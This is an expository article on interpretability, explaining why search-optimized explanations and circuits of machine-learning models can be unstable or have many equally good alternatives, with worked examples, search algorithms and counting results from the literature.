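# Instability of search-optimized explanations and the multiplicity of equally good rationales

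## What a search-optimized explanation is and how two can disagree

A search-optimized explanation is an account of a machine-learning model's behaviour that an algorithm produces by scoring many candidates against a stated objective and returning the best one it finds. Researchers use such explanations for loan decisions, medical scans, text classifiers and the inner workings of language models. The algorithm usually returns a single explanation, but quite often another would have scored just as well, and a second run, a different objective or a fresh sample of data would have produced it.

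A model here is a function that takes an input, such as the features of a loan application, and returns an output, such as "approve". A prediction is the output on one input. The simplest kind of explanation is a subset of the input's features that was enough for the output, such as three fields or eight words. A rule also covers other inputs, so any applicant with the stated properties should get the same answer. Watson, Gultchin and colleagues, in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, describe how Anchors, a well-known rule-finding method, chooses a rule. It considers rules whose precision (the share of inputs satisfying the rule that get the same output from the model) meets a threshold, and selects the one that covers the most inputs.

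A circuit is a subset of a neural network's components and connections that is claimed to carry out a particular behaviour. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) define it formally by treating the network as a graph, with neurons as nodes and connections as edges. A circuit is then any subgraph with at least one path from an input to an output. Nearly any subgraph meets this definition, so circuits have to be selected by a score, such as circuit error, the share of inputs on which the circuit alone and the full network give different outputs. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) prefer a working definition of a circuit as a sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial fraction of the full model's performance on a task. They accept that what counts as a circuit then depends on the method used to find it.

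### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

For subsets of features, two widely used scores come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people marked the passages that support each answer:

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r)

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

Here x is the input, r is the chosen set of features, and m gives the model's probability for the class it originally predicted. Sufficiency is how much this probability drops when only r stays in the input. A low value is good, so the name is a little misleading. Comprehensiveness is how much the probability drops when only r is removed, and a high value is good.

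Most models cannot run on an input with missing features, so both formulas involve an unstated choice about what replaces those features. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, write an explanation as a string of ones and zeros, one per feature, and add an explicit Replace function that fills the positions marked 0. They compared five ways of doing this for text, including deleting the words, swapping in a special mask token and averaging over possible substitutes. If a classifier was trained without mask tokens, its response to one depends heavily on factors such as its random starting weights, which makes the score partly arbitrary.

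The scores can also be gamed. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) reports that adding an extra procedure around a text classifier raised the comprehensiveness of randomly picked rationales from 0.05 to 0.65 on one dataset, while the classifier's F1 score, a measure of predictive accuracy, stayed at 58.2. Faithfulness, meaning how well an explanation matches what the model computes, is therefore always relative to a stated test.

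### A model with four features

Suppose a model has four features, a, b, c and d, each either present or absent. It outputs yes (1) if a and b are both present, or if c and d are both present, and no (0) otherwise. All four features are present in the input to explain. Removing a feature means setting it to absent.

If we keep only a and b, the output stays yes, so the sufficiency score is 1 − 1 = 0, which is perfect. If we keep only one of them, the output becomes no. Both features are therefore needed, which makes {a,b} a minimal sufficient explanation. By symmetry, {c,d} is one too. There are no others, because any set that preserves the yes must contain at least one of these pairs.

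The usual measure of how far two such sets agree is Jaccard overlap, the number of elements they share divided by the number in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Identical sets score 1 and disjoint sets score 0. The sets {a,b} and {c,d} have an overlap of 0/4 = 0, so two flawless answers can disagree completely. The overlap between {a,b} and {a,c} is 1/3. These scores should be compared with the overlap between random sets. Mahale (2026) calculates in *Explanation Multiplicity* that two random pairs out of four features overlap by 0.39 on average, whereas two random circuits of 200 connections in the small language model GPT-2, which has 32,491 connections, overlap by about 0.003.

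Comprehensiveness gives a quite different picture of the same model.

| Features chosen | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|
| {a,b} or {c,d} | 0 | 0 |
| {a,c}, {a,d}, {b,c} or {b,d} | 1 | 1 |
| any three features | 0 | 1 |

Removing a and b changes nothing, since c and d are still enough for a yes. The pairs with the best possible sufficiency therefore have the worst possible comprehensiveness. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) explains that, in general, a set can be sufficient without being necessary whenever the features outside it also matter. It proposes combining the two errors, with weight α on sufficiency and 1 − α on necessity. In the four-feature model, {a,b} and {c,d} have an error of 1 − α, and the four mixed pairs have an error of α. When α is above one half, {a,b} and {c,d} tie for best. When it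 is below one half, the four mixed pairs tie, and at exactly one half all six pairs do. With three features allowed, four sets tie at zero error for every α. No weight or size limit produces a unique winner unless the explanation lists all four features.

A full answer has to contain an "or". *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2020), which studies yes/no classifiers, defines the complete reason for a decision as all its minimal sufficient explanations joined by "or". In this example, the complete reason is "(a and b) or (c and d)", which is the model itself. The paper defines a feature as necessary if it appears in all of those explanations. No feature does here, so the decision stays yes if any single feature is lost.

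Trained networks show similar patterns. In *What made you do this?*, Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018) looked for minimal sufficient sets one at a time, masking each before looking for the next, until the remaining features no longer supported the output. In one beer review that a neural network rated as positive about aroma, they found three separate groups of words that were each sufficient alone. Because the sets cannot overlap, the procedure can still miss alternatives. For example, Darwiche and Hirth's applicant Greg gets into college because he passed the entrance exam and had applied before, and equally because he passed the exam and has work experience. Both reasons include the exam result, so masking the first would prevent the procedure from finding the second.

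In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) selected 12 neurons per question in language models and tested all 4,096 subsets of them. Each question had two steps, such as a riddle about The Lion King whose answer is Scar and whose intermediate step is Simba. Overwriting all 12 neurons with their values from the simpler first-step question usually shifted the model's preference from the answer to the intermediate step. Where it did, two subsets with no neuron in common could each produce the shift alone in 3 of 10 questions for Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 for Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 for Gemma-3-1B. These are small models, and the test measured their relative preference, not the text they went on to write. Strictly, the parallel is with {a,c} and {b,d}, either of which overturns the output when removed. But because Yavuz tried every subset of the 12, the redundancy within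 that group cannot be the result of a search that stopped early.

### Instability and multiplicity

Instability and explanation multiplicity are easy to confuse. Instability is a change in the returned explanation when the search is rerun with a different seed (the number that starts a program's random choices), data sample or settings. Explanation multiplicity is the existence of several different explanations that score equally or nearly equally well, whether or not any search finds them.

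Suppose a search goes through the pairs in alphabetical order and keeps the first one with the best sufficiency score. It returns {a,b} every time, on any machine and with any seed. The result is reproducible, but it leaves out half the answer. The exact share depends on the measure used. For example, the model outputs yes for 7 of its 16 possible inputs, and the rule "a and b" accounts for 4 of those 7.

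Now suppose the search starts from all four features and goes through them in alphabetical order, deleting each one if the answer stays yes without it. It deletes a and b, cannot delete c or d, and returns {c,d} just as reliably. *On Computing Relevant Features for Explaining NBCs* (2022) applies deletion in a set order to naive Bayes classifiers, a simple family of probabilistic models, and reports that alphabetical order gave longer explanations than dropping the less relevant features early.

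Breaking the tie with a coin flip would be more informative than either. Two runs would then disagree half the time, and five runs would all return the same pair 1 time in 16.

Instability can also occur without multiplicity. If we reduce the model to "a and b", its only minimal sufficient explanation is {a,b}, but a search that stops early might return {a,b,c} on one run and {a,b,d} on the next. This instability is a defect of the search, and more computing time should fix it.

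Nor does a steady answer have to be a good one. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, studied SHAP, which credits each feature with a share of the output. SHAP estimates these shares by sampling and does not search for a best set, but people read its top-ranked features in much the same way. In their example a credit model turns down an applicant, Alice. One run puts credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration on top. Another run, on the same model and the same application, puts savings, checking account status and credit history there, for a Jaccard overlap of 0. Condensing the comparison data with a clustering method, K-Means, made the runs agree far better. On a large credit dataset, however, 78 to 90 percent of the comparisons between these steadier top-three lists and a reference computed from the full data showed more disagreement than a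 randomized baseline. (Hwang and colleagues use "explanation multiplicity" for the run-to-run variation, which in the terms above is instability.)

### Four sources of disagreement

Randomness in the search is the most visible source: random starting points, random proposals, random tie-breaks. The coin flip above is the minimal case.

Many scores are averages over inputs, so they depend on which inputs are sampled. If all 16 inputs are equally common, the rules "a and b" and "c and d" each cover four of them and tie on coverage. A sample in which c and d happen to occur together slightly more often than a and b favors the second rule, and another sample may favor the first. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) make this point about circuits in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*. A typical method averages each component's importance score over a finite set of inputs and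 then applies a cut-off, so small fluctuations in the scores can cause large differences in the circuit. In their view, a circuit depends on the whole estimation pipeline as well as on the model.

The choice of objective or settings can reverse a verdict, as the table shows. So can the method of filling in missing features. If a coin flip decides whether each one is present, instead of all being set to absent, the sufficiency score of {a,c} falls from 1 to 0.25, because b or d is present three times in four. Anyone who accepts near-optimal explanations, meaning those within a stated tolerance of the best score, would now have to accept all six pairs at a tolerance of 0.25. This kind of disagreement can occur even without redundancy in the model. For plain "a and b", the smallest set that preserves the yes is {a,b}, while the smallest set whose removal changes it to a no is {a} or {b} alone.

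The remaining source of disagreement, and the only one that comes from the model itself, is real redundancy, like the "or" in the four-feature example. Makou and colleagues argue that when a network can route a computation through several pathways, an algorithm that prunes connections one by one has to keep some and discard others, and slight changes in the inputs can change which ones it keeps. Their circuits differed in structure, but they found no reliable evidence that the circuits computed different things. Low Jaccard overlap between two circuits is therefore compatible with a single mechanism. More seeds and larger samples reduce the disagreement due to chance but don't affect redundancy.

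### One fixed model or many retrained ones

All of this concerns a single trained model. Retraining raises a separate question. Imagine training data in which a, b, c and d are always either all present or all absent. One training run may produce a model that computes "a and b", another a model that computes "c and d", and both fit the data perfectly. Their explanations differ because the models differ. For the first model {c,d} is simply wrong: keep only c and d and it outputs no. For the "or" model both explanations are true at once. (The set of all models in a class that fit nearly as well as the best one is the Rashomon set.)

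Varying one seed at a time distinguishes these cases. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) did this for neural networks trained on online-course data. Five training seeds produced large swings in feature importance, while five seeds for the explanation method produced small ones, and almost none for two courses. But Hwang and colleagues found that training seeds generally mattered more on their smaller datasets (392 and 988 records) and the explanation method's seeds more on their larger ones (about 45,000).

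When each retrained model is explained using its own held-out data, the explanations may differ because of the model, the sample, or both. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) separates these effects by comparing explanations, at equal sample sizes, from one model on two separate samples, two models on the same sample, and two models on separate samples. If one model's explanations have low Jaccard overlap across samples, retraining cannot be the only cause of the disagreement.

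### Why an auditor cares

An auditor uses an explanation to support a conclusion about a system, and a second auditor should reach the same conclusion. Mahale tested this on GPT-2, using one tool with many defensible settings. In 73.2 percent of pairs of settings, the two settings led to different statements for the regulatory file.

Even if auditors agreed on an explanation, they could miss bias in the classifier. Darwiche and Hirth describe a college-admission classifier that accepts anyone with good grades who also passed the entrance exam, is male, or comes from a rich hometown. Sex and hometown are protected features, which should play no part in the decision. Lisa has good grades, passed the exam and comes from a rich hometown, so her admission has two minimal sufficient explanations, {grades, exam} and {grades, hometown}. The decision about Lisa is unbiased, because she would get in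 whatever her sex or hometown. But Darwiche and Hirth prove that a classifier is biased if any of its decisions has a minimal sufficient explanation containing a protected feature, so {grades, hometown} shows that this one is biased. For example, Heather and Nancy both have good grades, failed the exam and are not male, but the classifier admits Heather, who comes from a rich hometown, and rejects Nancy, who does not. An auditor whose search always returned {grades, exam} for Lisa would not discover this bias by rerunning it.

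## Search algorithms for explanations and where chance enters

A text of 50 words contains about 10.3 billion different sets of 10 words. Scoring one set requires running the model at least once on an altered input. A typical budget is about 1,000 runs per explanation, so the search tries roughly one set in ten million. Hase and colleagues report in the supplement to *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods* that random search took five hours to explain 500 long documents with 1,000 runs each. At that speed, scoring all 10.3 billion sets would take almost 12 years for a single prediction. Circuit searches have far more candidates, since the number of possible sets of 200 connections in GPT-2 has more than 500 digits. The result of any practical search therefore depends on which candidates it tries and when it stops.

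### Random search and local search

Random search draws random sets of the right size, scores each one and keeps the best. The seed determines every candidate. The chance that at least one of 1,000 draws falls in the best 0.1 percent of all sets is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 percent, and for the best 1 percent it is nearly certain. But the best 0.1 percent of 10.3 billion sets is still about 10 million sets. If many of these score about equally well, two runs can both find high-scoring sets and almost never return the same one.

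Parallel local search, which Hase and colleagues introduced, spends the same budget on improving a few candidates:

1. Draw ten random sets and score them.
2. From each, propose a new set by swapping one kept word for one dropped word. If the search has already scored the result, keep swapping until a new set comes up.
3. Move to the new set only if its score is strictly better.
4. Stop each of the ten runs after 100 scores, and return the best set found.

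A set of 10 words out of 50 has 10 × 40 = 400 neighbours that differ by one swap. A run with 99 proposals therefore cannot try all the neighbours of even one set. It stops because it has used up its proposals, and a better set may well be one swap away.

The strict rule in step 3 also settles ties in favor of whichever set the search reached first. In the four-feature model, where {a,b} and {c,d} tie for the best sufficiency, a run that starts at {a,b} stays there. A run that starts at a mixed pair such as {a,c} moves to whichever of the two perfect pairs it draws first. Ten independent runs would almost always reach both (the chance that all ten end at the same pair is 1 in 512), but a program that returns one winner discards the other without reporting it.

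### Beam search

Beam search builds an explanation one feature at a time, keeping several partial versions at each step. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, used it to rank all the words of a sentence by importance. Their test sentences averaged 19 words, and 19 words have about 1.2 × 10^17 possible orders. They averaged comprehensiveness and sufficiency over every cut-off in the ranking, so a ranking of only the first few words already has a partial score. The search tries every word in first place and keeps the B best, where B is the beam size. It then extends each of these with each remaining word in turn, again keeps the B best, and repeats until all the words are ranked.

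This procedure uses no random draw, so a second run returns the same ranking. The arbitrary choices are the beam size and the tie-breaking rule. In the four-feature model, no single feature preserves the yes output, so all four tie under sufficiency. With a beam of one, a program that breaks ties alphabetically picks a, then b, and never considers {c,d}. With a wider beam, the program keeps both {a,b} and {c,d} but must still choose between them at the end, unless the researcher keeps several of the remaining sets, as some have done for images.

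Widening the beam from 50 to 100 raised Zhou and Shah's average comprehensiveness only from 0.739 to 0.740 and left sufficiency at 0.020, so the quality of the explanations hardly depends on this setting. The two beams could still return different rankings, because when rankings score almost equally, a small change in settings can change which one scores best.

Some beam searches do use a random seed. Taylor search, which Hase and colleagues also tested, starts its beam from a random explanation and uses gradients to predict which swap will help most.

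### Genetic algorithms

A genetic algorithm works on a whole population of candidates. Zhou and Hu (2023), in *Evolutionary Approaches to Explainable Machine Learning*, review methods of this kind, which repeat cycles of selection, recombination and mutation. For the 50-word text, a simple version looks like this:

1. Encode each candidate as a string of 50 ones and zeros, where a one keeps the word, and fill the first generation with random strings.
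2. Compute the fitness of each string, for example its sufficiency with a penalty for every word kept.
3. Select parents, with better odds for fitter strings.
4. Cross two parents by joining the start of one string to the end of the other.
5. Mutate the child by flipping an occasional digit at random, and repeat from step 2 with the new generation until the budget runs out.

With 50 strings per generation, 1,000 model runs allow 20 generations. The seed affects the first generation, the choice of parents, the crossing point and the mutations, so chance enters in more places than in any of the searches above.

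Crossing two equally good explanations can produce worse ones. If {a,b} is written as 1100 and {c,d} as 0011, crossing them after the first digit gives 1011 and 0100, crossing in the middle gives 1111 and 0000, and crossing after the third digit gives 1101 and 0010. None of these children is a minimal sufficient explanation. The rarer pair is disrupted more often because its copies are more likely to be crossed with the other pair. A small population therefore tends to settle on whichever pair was more common early on, and a new seed can change the result. Zhou and Hu point out that a population lets the designer reward diversity explicitly, which could preserve both pairs.

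Rules are harder to search for than sets of words, because checking each candidate takes so many model runs. In *Computing Rule-Based Explanations by Leveraging Counterfactuals*, Geng, Schleich and Suciu (2022) build rules from conditions of the form "at most" or "at least" the applicant's current value, such as "everyone with an income of at most 500 is refused". The rule is true only if no combination of the other features leads to approval. One of their datasets has 34 features. A rule that fixes 10 of them leaves 24 free, so a full check takes N^24 model runs if each feature has N possible values.

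They run a second search for exceptions, using an existing tool that finds changes to an application that would reverse the decision. If the tool finds an approved applicant who satisfies the rule, the algorithm expands the rule to include the features the tool changed and continues. The genetic version of this method always produced rules that passed the check, although 12.4 percent contained a superfluous condition. About 87 percent of the rules from Anchors, which estimates precision from samples, failed. However, a rule that passes may still have exceptions, because tools that sample a few values per feature can miss some.

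### Pruning a circuit edge by edge

The best-known search algorithm for circuits is ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), introduced by Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. It needs prompts that trigger a behaviour and corrupted prompts that do not. For example, GPT-2 continues "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with 18 or a higher number. In the corrupted version, the start year ends in 01, so almost any two-digit ending gives a later year.

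ACDC starts with the full network and works backwards from the output. At each node it takes the incoming connections, or edges, one at a time. It replaces the value that normally passes along the edge with the value from the corrupted prompt, and measures how far the model's output moves. The measure is KL divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. With G for the full model and H for the circuit so far, ACDC deletes the edge for good if

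D(G, H without the edge) − D(G, H) < τ

where τ is a threshold that the researcher sets. Because each test compares the new circuit with the previous one, τ limits the damage per deletion but not the total, and a thousand deletions could each cost just under τ.

ACDC is deterministic once the prompts, the threshold and the order of the edges are fixed. The order affects the result because each deletion changes the circuit in which ACDC tests the next edge. Conmy and colleagues built a tiny network in which either of two inputs is enough for the output, and ACDC deleted the input it visited first and kept the other. Reversing the order would make ACDC keep the input it had deleted and delete the other, with the same score. They treat the order as a setting and by default visit higher-numbered attention heads (the components that move information between words) before lower-numbered ones, but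 in one task they got better results by reversing this.

On the war example, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, and earlier researchers had identified all 68 by hand. But the hand-built circuit, as Conmy and colleagues encoded it, has 262 edges, so ACDC left out 194 of them.

Even the exact form of the test affects the result. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes ACDC as deleting an edge if patching it changes the metric by less than τ in either direction. The original rule has no absolute value, so it also deletes edges whose removal improves the score. This matters when the score is task performance, because some heads in GPT-2 push the output away from the correct answer. Conmy and colleagues could not recover those heads on a name-prediction task when they optimized for the margin between the right and wrong names.

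### Scoring every edge at once

ACDC needs a separate model run for every edge it tests. Edge attribution patching, or EAP, estimates all the effects together. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, needed only two forward passes and one backward pass (the computation that yields gradients) for each pair of prompts. The score for an edge from component u to component v is

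score(u → v) = (z′ − z) · ∇L

where z is what u sends on the normal prompt, z′ is what it sends on the corrupted one, and ∇L is the rate at which the loss L changes with the input to v. In other words, EAP multiplies the size of the change by the slope. It averages the scores over many prompts and keeps the k edges with the largest absolute values.

This linear estimate is often poor. In a small model that completes Python documentation, Syed and colleagues found that EAP scores explained only 27 percent of the variance in the true effects. EAP still recovered the hand-built circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks. Makou and colleagues explain that the ranking of the edges matters more than the accuracy of each score.

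The slope can also be zero even though the edge matters. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, address this with EAP-IG (the IG stands for integrated gradients), which averages the slope over several blends of the corrupted and normal inputs. They used five. An "or" makes the difference clear. Conmy and colleagues write an "or" of two inputs x and y as

1 − max(0, 1 − x − y)

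When x and y are both 1, changing either one slightly has no effect, so the slope is zero and EAP gives both edges a score of 0. If x and y instead rise together from 0 to 1 in five steps, the slope is 1 at 0.2 and 0.4, and 0 at 0.6, 0.8 and 1. The average is 0.4, so EAP-IG gives each edge a score of 0.4 in absolute value. On the same "or", ACDC keeps one input, EAP gives no basis for keeping either, and EAP-IG ranks them equal. If the cut-off allows only one of them, tie-breaking determines which is kept.

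EAP-IG has no seed or random starting point, but the researcher still has to turn its edge scores into a circuit. Taking the top n edges can leave components with no path to the output. Hanna and colleagues therefore build the circuit backwards from the output, each time adding the highest-scoring edge that feeds into it. They looked for circuits that recover at least 85 percent of the model's performance. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) used a threshold of 80 percent and binary search to find the smallest circuit that meets it. Binary search assumes that a larger circuit is never less faithful, and it can stop at the wrong size when that assumption is false.

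Hanna and colleagues accept that many circuits may reach a given level of faithfulness, but argue that a circuit that is also complete should be relatively unique. A complete circuit includes every important component, even those that hurt performance. If they are right, part of the multiplicity comes from not requiring completeness. They add that completeness is demanding to test and that the best method is unclear. They also found that a circuit can resemble an accepted one without being faithful. On the name-prediction task, the smallest EAP circuit that contained 90 percent of the components in the hand-built circuit had a faithfulness of 0.

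Newer methods replace some arbitrary choices with others. Edge-pruning methods learn a weight between 0 and 1 for every edge by gradient descent. Makou and colleagues report that one of these methods found circuits in GPT-2 that were as faithful as those from ACDC and EAP, with fewer than half the edges. Its results depend on a size penalty, a learning rate and the initial edge weights, rather than on the order in which edges are visited. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) combines gradient scores with pruning, partly because EAP can miss interactions between components. *Beyond Patching* (2026) proposes a method designed for consistency, and points out that EAP and EAP-IG both require a corrupted prompt that lines up with the original, and another researcher could choose a different corrupted prompt.

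### How the text searches compared in 2021

In 2021, Hase and colleagues ran the main comparison of search methods for text, using BERT classifiers, which are small by current standards. They trained ten models with different seeds on each of six datasets and gave every method the same budget, typically 1,000 passes per explanation. Only parallel local search consistently beat random search. It beat the second-best method by up to 5.4 points for sufficiency and up to 17 points for comprehensiveness, where a point is a probability difference of 0.01.

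Several more sophisticated methods did worse than drawing sets at random. On BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions about short passages, random search reached a comprehensiveness of 55.8 for ordinary models, compared with 46.3 for Taylor search and 30.0 for gradient descent search. Parallel local search, by contrast, reached 72.8.

The advantage of parallel local search depends on the length of the text. For the 500 shortest sentences in SST-2, a set of movie reviews, Hase and colleagues could score every possible explanation. Parallel local search matched the best sufficiency score and came within 0.01 points of the best comprehensiveness score, but random search came within 0.3 points of the best on both. On FEVER, whose documents run to about 300 words, parallel local search was still improving when the budget ran out. With ten times the budget, it would probably have found better, and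 therefore different, explanations.

### Scores on inputs unlike the training data

All these searches score a candidate by running the model on an input it would never normally receive, such as a review with 40 of its 50 words missing. Critics had already objected that when accuracy falls on such inputs, nobody can tell whether the cause is the missing information or the strangeness of the input. Hase and colleagues reject this objection for a single trained model, because removing the words clearly caused the change in its output.

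Their own objection is that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data about which features count as evidence, when it also partly reflects chance. Imagine a BERT model that learned to rate single words as positive or negative. To explain a rating, we replace the word with a mask token and compare the two outputs. But the model never saw a mask token while learning this task, so its response to one is largely an accident. The importance score is the difference between that response and the learned rating. A search then maximizes the whole score, including the part due to chance.

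Hase and colleagues propose adding a second copy of each training example with most of the words removed at random and the label unchanged. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average and made the models far more robust to missing words. The explanations also scored worse. On BoolQ, for example, the comprehensiveness that random search could reach fell from 55.8 to 31.6. The researchers conclude that high scores on ordinary models are partly an artefact, because it is easier to push a model's confidence to 0 or 1 with inputs it has never seen. The remedy has to be applied before deployment, because an auditor can't apply it to a finished model without changing the model under audit.

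### Optimizing the score itself

Zhou and Shah argue that if comprehensiveness and sufficiency measure the quality of an explanation, researchers can search directly for the explanation that scores best on them. Most explanation methods instead start from an intuition about importance, and researchers score the results only afterwards. LIME, for example, fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the input. Beam search scored 0.720 on comprehensiveness minus sufficiency, compared with 0.649 for LIME, the best of the conventional methods. Beam search was also slightly faster.

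Search-optimized explanations may be subject to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once people optimize for it. Zhou and Shah looked for signs of this and found few. Their explanations did reasonably well on three of four other measures, and they traced the poor result on the fourth to a flaw in that measure. They also scrambled the word rankings. If the search had exploited unusual reactions to particular word combinations, its scores should have collapsed, but they declined only slightly faster than those of other methods.

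*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* shows that the same scores can be raised by changing the model instead of the explanations. The procedure adds a detector that recognizes whether an input is a normal text, only the explanation's words, or the text without those words. The modified model returns the original classifier's output for a normal text, a confidence of 1 for the explanation alone, and a confidence of 0 for the text without it. On movie reviews, this raised the comprehensiveness of one method's explanations from 0.18 to 0.89 without changing the predictions or explanations for normal texts. Randomly chosen words, scored this way, scored higher than the unmodified versions of every method tested.

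These results are compatible. Zhou and Shah studied an ordinary classifier that nobody had tampered with, and better scores tended to go with better results elsewhere. The Goodhart paper shows that the score guarantees nothing when someone controls how the model responds to incomplete inputs, as a company that supplies both the model and the explanation does. The paper still treats current metrics as first attempts in need of refinement.

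Stating an objective is still useful because it lets others test the explanation, which they cannot do if it rests only on an intuition about importance. If a developer says that ten words have the best sufficiency score under a given way of removing the rest, anyone with access to the model can recompute the score, run a longer search and perhaps find a better set, or an equally good one that shares no words with the first.

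However, passing the test shows only that the search worked. Zhou and Shah note that any explanation method can be made to rank first by scoring other explanations on their distance from its output. The choice of objective therefore needs support from evidence that the search could not optimize. To obtain such evidence, Zhou and Shah planted words or sentences in the training data that determined the label, so they knew what the model had to rely on. When they planted single words, beam search and LIME both identified them perfectly. When they planted whole sentences in texts of both classes, planted words made up 67 percent of the top-ranked words from beam search and 72 percent of those from LIME. When they planted sentences in only one class, the figures were 92 percent for beam search and 84 percent for LIME.

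## Mathematical results on how many explanations a decision can have

For simple models, we can count the explanations with a perfect score without running a search. The four-feature model has two such explanations. Other models that are just as easy to write down have millions, and the number can double with every two features added.

### Two choices for every pair

Suppose a model has 2n features, arranged in n pairs, and outputs yes if at least one feature of every pair is present:

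(a1 or b1) and (a2 or b2) and … and (an or bn)

The input being explained contains all the features. A set that contains neither feature of some pair is not sufficient, because removing everything outside the set leaves that pair empty and changes the output to no. A set with at least one feature from every pair is sufficient, but if it contains both features of a pair, one of them can be removed. The minimal sufficient explanations are therefore the sets with exactly one feature from each pair. There are two choices for each pair, so n pairs give 2^n explanations, or 1,048,576 for 20 pairs.

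Each of these explanations has 20 features, so a penalty for size does not favor any of them. Swapping every feature in one for the other member of its pair gives an explanation that shares no features with it. A search that deletes features in alphabetical order would return b1 to b20 on every run. If the order were random, all 1,048,576 explanations would be equally likely. Two runs would then share ten features on average, for a Jaccard overlap of about one third, and would have about a one in a million chance of returning the same set.

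Other rules have even more explanations. If a model outputs yes whenever at least 20 of its 40 features are present, any 20 features form a minimal sufficient explanation, so there are 137,846,528,820 explanations. This is the maximum for 40 features, by Emanuel Sperner's 1928 theorem about collections of sets in which no set contains another.

Neural networks and random forests can represent both rules, so their decisions can have this many explanations too. The construction does not show whether a network trained on real data contains anything similar, which is an empirical question.

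### Shallow decision trees

Decision trees have a reputation for being easy to interpret. A tree tests one feature at a time, and each input follows a single path to a leaf that gives the output. The features on the path are an obvious explanation, but Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021), in *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees*, prove that there can be exponentially many others, even when the tree is shallow. (They call minimal sufficient explanations "sufficient reasons".)

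Their tree is complete, and every node tests a different feature, so a tree of depth k has 2^k − 1 features. Suppose that the bottom nodes output yes if their feature is present, and that all features are present in the input. If a tree of some depth has s minimal sufficient explanations, a tree one level deeper has s² + s. The deeper tree has a new root with two of the smaller trees below it. An explanation that includes the root feature only has to cover the subtree that the input enters, which gives s options. An explanation that leaves it out has to cover both subtrees, because the input might enter either one, which gives s² options.

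A tree of depth 1 has one minimal sufficient explanation, and trees of depths 2 to 6 have 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. The depth-6 tree has 63 features, but each input goes through only six tests. The six features on that path form just one of the 3,263,442 explanations.

Audemard and colleagues state this result for every input, but their proof works only if both subtrees give the input the same output. If the subtree the input does not enter always gives the opposite output, the path is the only minimal sufficient explanation.

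Keeping only the smallest explanations does not solve the problem. In a second construction, the tree tests a1. If a1 is absent, it outputs yes or no depending on b1, and if a1 is present, it moves on to a2, and so on. After the last pair it tests one final feature, c. When all features are present, an explanation needs c and one feature from each pair, so this is the pair formula with one required feature added. With 20 pairs, the tree has only 83 nodes, but 1,048,576 explanations tie for smallest, with 21 features each. (The paper's theorem gives the number as 2^√(n−1) for n features, but the proof gives 2^((n−1)/2), which matches this count.)

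Audemard and colleagues also counted explanations for trees trained on 90 real datasets. One image from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, had 482,185,073,664 minimal sufficient explanations, and the two they printed as examples differ in many pixels. In practice, there were far fewer explanations of the smallest size than the theorem allows. For trees that distinguish 3s from 8s, the median image had about 14.8 million minimal sufficient explanations but only 32 of the smallest size. But for 4s and 9s, 16 of 1,000 images reached the researchers' limit of 10,000 smallest explanations.

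Such a long list can have a useful summary. Another MNIST image had 19,115,685 minimal sufficient explanations, but 6 pixels appeared in all of them and only 94 appeared in any. For a decision tree, an algorithm can find both groups of features quickly without listing the explanations. An algorithm can also compute the share of explanations that contain each feature, although this took too long for some inputs in 3 of the 90 datasets. The summary is uninformative for the pair formula, because every feature appears in exactly half of the explanations.

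### Necessary reasons

An explanation can also identify which changes would overturn a decision, rather than which features are enough to keep it. *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (Darwiche and Ji, 2022) defines a necessary reason as a minimal set of features that will change the decision if altered in the right way. Other researchers call this a contrastive explanation.

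To overturn the yes in the four-feature model, we have to break both {a,b} and {c,d}. Removing one feature from each is enough, so the necessary reasons are {a,c}, {a,d}, {b,c} and {b,d}. These are the mixed pairs that had the best comprehensiveness and the worst sufficiency. The two kinds of reason are two ways of writing the same formula:

(a and b) or (c and d) = (a or c) and (a or d) and (b or c) and (b or d)

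The left side lists the sufficient reasons and the right side the necessary ones. In general, a necessary reason is a minimal set of features that includes at least one from every sufficient reason, and vice versa.

A decision can have very many sufficient reasons but few necessary ones, or the reverse. The formula with 20 pairs has 1,048,576 sufficient reasons and 20 necessary reasons, {a1,b1} to {a20,b20}. Swapping "and" and "or" in the formula swaps these two numbers.

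Darwiche and Ji prove that a decision made by a decision tree has at most as many necessary reasons as the tree has leaves with a different output, so the list is always manageable. This is because any change that overturns the decision must lead the input to one of those leaves, and each leaf has one smallest set of features that must change to reach it. It follows that a decision tree for the swapped formula would need at least 1,048,576 leaves that output no. Other kinds of model can represent that formula compactly, so the bound does not help with them.

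The counts from Audemard and colleagues show how large the difference is in trained trees. The table gives the median count per decision.

| Dataset | Sufficient reasons | Smallest sufficient reasons | Necessary reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 16 | 2 | 13 |
| Recidivism | 10,387 | 2 | 54 |
| Spambase (spam email) | 15,712 | 4 | 50 |
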